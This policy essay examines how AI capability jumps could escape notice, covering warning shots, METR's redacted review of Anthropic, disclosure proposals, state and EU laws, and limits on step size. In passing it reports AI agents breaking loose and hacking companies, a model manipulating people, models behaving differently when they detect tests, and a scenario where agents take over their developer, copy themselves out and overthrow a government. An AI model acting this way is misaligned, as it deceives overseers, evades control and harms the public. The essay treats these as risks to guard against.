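Individual cases are more useful than averages for understanding how a jump can happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the 1919 jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't compete with ships on that route until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Once they could, 16 years of gains in speed showed up in the record all at once, and aeroplanes crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. Similarly, if AI models become steadily better at planning and hacking while they still can't act for long without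 supervision, those gains could all take effect at once when they no longer need it.

Nuclear weapons came from a newly discovered physical process and about $23 billion in spending (in 2018 dollars). Grace suggests that both could have contributed to the jump. An AI company could more easily match that spending than discover a comparable process.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But ship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and against that trend the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. This matters for AI because its progress has sped up too. A model that looks like a leap on the old trend may be close to normal on the new one, though that wouldn't make it easier to control.

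### Small steps at high speed

In November 2026 Christiano gave a series of lectures in Toronto, which Wells (2026) describes in *Driverless*. Christiano opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". If development continued as fast as possible, Christiano thought the odds were roughly even, and saw a meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano also said he thought the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed (Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*). He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

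These warnings are compatible with gradual progress, though they may sound as if Christiano now agrees with Yudkowsky. One section of *Takeoff Speeds* was already titled "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI will automate AI research, the loop that METR looked for at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) comments in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing.

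Steps can stay small while the time between them shrinks. Models would cross a 3-point range in 1.3 months at twice the industry's recent pace, and in about eight days at ten times the recent pace. Every developer might then have a model in the range, but none would have time to investigate a failure before the next model was ready. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice things going wrong and respond properly.

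The two therefore agree more about the danger than they used to, but their remaining disagreement affects what developers should do. If Christiano is right that the steps are small, slowing down would give developers more time with models whose failures they can correct. If W is close to zero, as Yudkowsky's argument implies, slowing down near the dangerous range would bring few extra warnings, and developers would have to stop before reaching it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, draws that conclusion and supports MIRI's call for an immediate halt.

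Christiano's takeover scenario also begins inside a company. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a group of AI agents gains control of its own developer, copies itself out of the company, and spreads through the internet's infrastructure before it overthrows the government. The public curve might show nothing unusual until the takeover was under way.

### Whether a rival's failure would be a warning

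A company that skips the range may still be prepared. If the industry moves in steps of about two points, some other developer will probably have a model inside the range, and that model's failure could warn everyone. This is the best reason to think that a smooth industry curve makes large individual steps safer.

A rival's model provides a useful warning only if it fails while people can still correct it, someone notices, the rival tells others in time, and the lesson applies to a model that another company trained differently. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones are met, the chance of a useful warning is 41%. At 60% each, it is 13%. A developer with a 58% chance of skipping the dangerous range and a 41% chance of a useful warning would have a 34% chance of getting neither practice nor warning, assuming the two are independent. More rivals would improve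 the odds, but by less than if their failures to warn were independent, because companies with similar habits may miss the same problems.

OpenAI's troubles in 2026 make it easier to believe that failures will happen, but they are less reassuring about whether people will notice. Christiano warned in Toronto that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model in the dangerous range could therefore look safe in every test and fail only in real use. Even then, people may not know that AI was responsible. After a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, AI's part in it remained unconfirmed, according to the LessWrong post.

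Companies can also be slow to share what they know. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI's agents began to break loose in May, but the company gave only a partial account at the end of July, and the public learned in August that things had been much worse. Two or three months passed between the first incidents and the first account. At 14 points a year, the industry gains 2.3 to 3.5 points in that time, about the width of the range in the illustration.

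Suppose the dangerous range runs from 170 to 173. One company's model at 171 fails seriously on 1 January, and the company reports the failure on 12 March. If a second company's staff started using a model at 175 on 1 March, the warning comes eleven days too late. If the second company is well ahead of everyone else, no rival will have reached the range before it, so there will be no warning.

A warning that arrives in time still has to change what people do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists eight criteria for a warning that leads to effective action. The event has to be likely, early enough, shocking, sudden and unexpected. It has to make people blame AI and oppose further AI development, and a suitable policy has to be ready. Based on the post's review of possible disasters, it is quite plausible that none will meet all the criteria. An AI-assisted cyberattack, for example,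 might mostly persuade people to buy more AI for defence.

The post applies these criteria to events that could make governments restrain AI development, so they are stricter than a warning between companies would need to meet. A developer can act on a rival's failure without a public shock if it believes the report and can run the same test on its own model before staff use it widely. Private warnings are therefore more likely to work than public ones, though a company under pressure to keep up could still decide that its own model is different.

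It could even be right, because companies use different data and methods, and a failure in one model doesn't prove that another will fail in the same way. But there is some evidence that failures carry over. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention an incident at Anthropic similar to OpenAI's the same year, except that the AI manipulated people instead of hacking companies. This suggests that models from different developers can share a tendency to exceed their limits but express it differently. A company that tested only for hacking after reading OpenAI's account could have missed the manipulation.

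The warning would be far more useful if the rival could explain what had caused the failure. NASA's engineers could tell another spacecraft builder to keep damaged wiring away from leaking coolant and pure oxygen. An AI company that retrains its model until the behaviour becomes rare can tell others what happened and which training seemed to help, but not whether the same cause is present in a model several points stronger.

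## What outsiders can find out before a release

Companies can't prepare for a rival's large step, and governments can't respond to one, until they know about it. Outsiders hear about unreleased models through five main channels. Except when information leaks, the developer controls most of what they learn.

| Channel | What it can show | How late it comes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company risk report | That an unreleased model exists, roughly how able it is, and what staff use it for | A month after the cut-off date, in August 2026 | The company |
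| System card | Detailed test results for one model | Six weeks after first internal use, for Claude Mythos Preview | The company |
| Outside evaluators | Scores of unreleased models and the pace of research | One to nine weeks after the period studied, in two METR assessments | The evaluator writes, and the company can redact |
| Report to a regulator | A summary of the risks from internal use | Usually up to three months | The law sets a minimum, and the public doesn't see the report |
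| Leak | That a model or method exists | Unpredictable, though OpenAI's Q* became known ten months before o1 | An employee, or nobody if it is an accident |

### Company reports and leaks

Risk reports are the only regular channel through which a developer has revealed a model it never meant to sell. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August report, but its previous report had come out in February. If Anthropic keeps to that six-month interval, a model that staff began using on 16 July, the day after the August report's cut-off, would first appear in a report seven months later. At 14 ECI points a year, models would improve by about 8 points in that time.

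Readers also see little of the evidence behind these reports. The February report relied substantially on internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey, but the public version only summarised them (METR, 2026). METR had seen some of this material and still found, in a review published in May, that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

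System cards contain far more test results, but they usually come out on the day of release, when the hidden period is over. In January 2025, METR argued that testing before release was not an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

Leaks can come much earlier, but they tend to be vague. The name Q* didn't show outsiders how well OpenAI's new method worked, and the employees who spoke to Axios in November 2026 gave no scores. A leak can prompt a journalist or legislator to ask questions, but outsiders can't tell from it whether a company is two points ahead or ten.

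### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, published in November 2026, is the most detailed look outsiders have had at a company's unreleased progress. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's offer included measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for training in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but according to Brinsa, the access exceeded METR's expectations.

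Brinsa considers the date each model became available to most employees one of the most useful facts. With that date, METR could place a model that was never released on the same timeline as public ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores. Bot Mutiny adds that Anthropic dropped one planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was on how the company divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe.

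Anthropic announced a closer arrangement on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes evaluators working in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers, while METR is there by invitation. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

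METR decided what to conclude, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can't veto findings and can require redactions only within predefined categories. But Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories, so the limit may not restrict it much.

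METR used its right to disclose and reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It also published a table describing what it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know that METR thinks progress has roughly doubled in speed and which kinds of evidence are missing, but they can't check most of the reasoning.

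Earlier reviews had gone more smoothly. METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance when it reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text. Those reviews were about whether a company's models might act against it. A study of the pace of research is harder to publish because its evidence is the research itself.

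### Whether the redactions were justified

Anthropic told METR that it had cut confidential details because they might help its rivals speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason and because the details were commercially sensitive.

This is a serious reason. Three other developers had reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's first, so useful ideas spread fast. Someone who worries about the pace of AI should not want a safety assessment to show every company how to match the fastest one.

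But the argument is much stronger for some of the missing evidence than for the rest. A description of a training method, or of the most important bottleneck, could save a rival months of work. A bare estimate of how much faster algorithms are improving would give a rival little to copy, though it might frighten them into spending more. Anthropic would also want to keep this secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was about safety.

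Readers lose a lot by not seeing the details, because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling. More readers might have spotted an error or a better explanation. Withholding a method seems justified, but withholding summary figures needs a better argument than Anthropic has given in public.

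More people could check the evidence without rivals getting it. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggests that Congress obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes using outside evaluators, since they can see commercially sensitive information and publish reasoned conclusions.

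Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that this is enough. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Companies don't yet make structured claims about safety that an auditor could prove wrong, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. If the only evidence is the judgement of a few insiders, other researchers can't turn it into a standard.

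The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a far more radical idea in *Plan A*, which imagines a deal between the United States and China. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) explains that everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher could see, such as training code or experimental results. Nobody would need to redact information to protect a lead. But every useful discovery would spread at once, so the plan depends on the countries being able to agree on bans when they see something dangerous.

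Evaluators also keep information about unreleased models confidential. METR limits it to the researchers directly involved, who discuss the models only by codename (METR, 2026). When METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, a few people outside Anthropic learned about the advance weeks before customers did, but their knowledge didn't help rivals or regulators.

### Four kinds of information about internal models

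Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a more routine approach. They want developers to report on any model that does sensitive internal work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining key systems, even if customers can also use it. For each kind of information, they accept that disclosure has risks and suggest a way to reduce them.

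| Information | Examples | Risk of disclosing it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, relation to public models, share of internal AI use that goes to internal models | Rivals learn about a new training run or speed up their own research | Publish after a short delay, or give only normalised figures |
| Usage | Tasks, time spent working without human direction, share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews | Rivals learn how the company works, or the public is alarmed | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
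| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat the company's own safeguards, results of misalignment tests | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn how to get past the safeguards | Redact the public version and send the rest securely |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, how staff report incidents | Companies avoid looking for problems they would have to reveal, or excuse weak rules by pointing to a rival's | Keep detailed reviews confidential |

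Charnock and colleagues admit that these remedies don't remove every risk. For example, a confidential report can still alarm the regulator who reads it. But they think finding weaknesses early is worth the remaining risk.

They would prioritize four disclosures, including how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones. This is close to asking for the size of the hidden gap, although a broad description could leave that unclear. They considered asking how long each internal model had been in use but judged this less important. Yet it would be one of the most useful facts for measuring the gap, as METR's work at Anthropic showed.

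Reports would be due every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use changed significantly. A 90-day schedule alone could miss a dangerous range 3 points wide, because a company gaining 14 ECI points a year gains about 3.5 in 90 days, and one moving twice as fast gains 7. But the company would decide which changes are significant, and Charnock and colleagues concede that it might be tempted to rush its reports if changes were frequent.

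Outsiders would also struggle to verify what a company wrote. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems optimistic for models that stay secret, since a false claim about one may never come to light. Their proposal to combine reports with visits by evaluators is better. For a METR study, four companies each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models.

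### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers don't have to publish the fuller report on a model until they make that model available to others.

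New York's RAISE Act has similar rules. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires a framework that covers internal use, as well as confidential quarterly summaries of the risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 and are enforced from August 2026. Companies that sign the code must report how a model has been used, including in the development and evaluation of other models. They send this report to the EU's AI Office when they put the model on the European market, so they don't send one for a model they only use internally.

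None of these rules would have made Model 2 public before Anthropic did. The New York law was not yet in effect, and the European report was not due because Anthropic never planned to sell the model. California's emergency office might have learned of it in confidence. But SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments, not a list of models and their scores, so a company could comply without making clear that it had a new and stronger model. The summaries are also due only every three months. If a model arrives at a random point in that cycle, the next summary is six weeks away on average, which is as long as Anthropic took to announce Mythos Preview.

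Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. California's SB 53 requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the EU code allows between 2 and 15 days. These rules could reveal a hidden model after something has gone wrong, but a large jump in ability doesn't trigger them. SB 53 also protects employees who report concerns about catastrophic risk to the authorities or their managers, which gives them an alternative to leaking.

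### Testing at fixed intervals

Outsiders learn about a step from reports after the company has taken it. A developer could divide the step into smaller ones by testing snapshots of the model during training, each time the run had used a set amount of extra computing power or a set time had passed. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Effective compute counts gains from better methods as well as extra chips. At the earlier illustrative rate of 8 points per tenfold increase, a fourfold increase adds 4.8 points, and testing at every doubling would reduce the interval to 2.4 points.

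Testing at every doubling of compute would require few tests late in a run. If a 90-day run uses compute at a constant rate, the last doubling takes 45 days and the one before it takes 22. The company might not have to stop training during the tests. Suppose evaluators start a two-week test on day 45 while the run continues. By the time they finish, the run has used 31% more compute, and the model is about 0.9 points stronger than the snapshot they tested.

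The main objection is that a snapshot can look much weaker than the finished model. Tests run only during pretraining would have missed the 6.6 points that DeepSeek gained from post-training. Evaluators would need to give each snapshot some post-training and good software to work with. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, points out that a weaker model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one.

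The tests may also fail to detect danger. In its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results. METR would also have been less confident that the risk was very low if customers had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, and nobody has that kind of evidence about a snapshot halfway through training.

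Testing at fixed intervals is still worthwhile because it costs little compared with a frontier training run and can catch surprises early. But it reduces the risk only if the company is prepared to stop when a result is bad.

### Limiting the size of a step

A stricter rule would forbid a developer to train a model more than a set distance beyond the last one it had tested thoroughly and used under supervision. Under the same illustrative formula, a 3-point limit would let effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.4 between models. Google's 7.2-point step with Gemini 3 Pro would have taken three models instead of one. The limit would prevent a developer from skipping a dangerous range of 3 points or more, but a developer taking full 3-point steps would still skip a one-point range two times out of three.

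Such a rule would be hard to write. Regulators could check how many chips a company uses, but a limit on chips alone would not have stopped DeepSeek's 6.6-point gain. A limit on effective compute would cover better methods, but only the developer knows how much its methods have improved. A limit on measured ability would avoid both problems, but the 90% interval around Claude Fable 5's score is more than six points wide, twice the permitted step.

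The developer could also take its small steps in quick succession and learn little from any of them. A minimum wait between models would prevent that. With a limit of 3 points and a wait of three months, no company could gain more than 12 points a year. That is slightly less than the industry's recent pace, and if that pace doubled, the limit would cut it by more than half. Because the rule would then limit speed as well as step size, a company that accepted it alone would fall behind any rival that didn't.

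Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of 2026, and that some industry leaders now want a wider slowdown. A shared limit would need outsiders who could check every company's internal models, including those it never planned to release. At Anthropic, METR worked from company records, and Anthropic could decline its requests.
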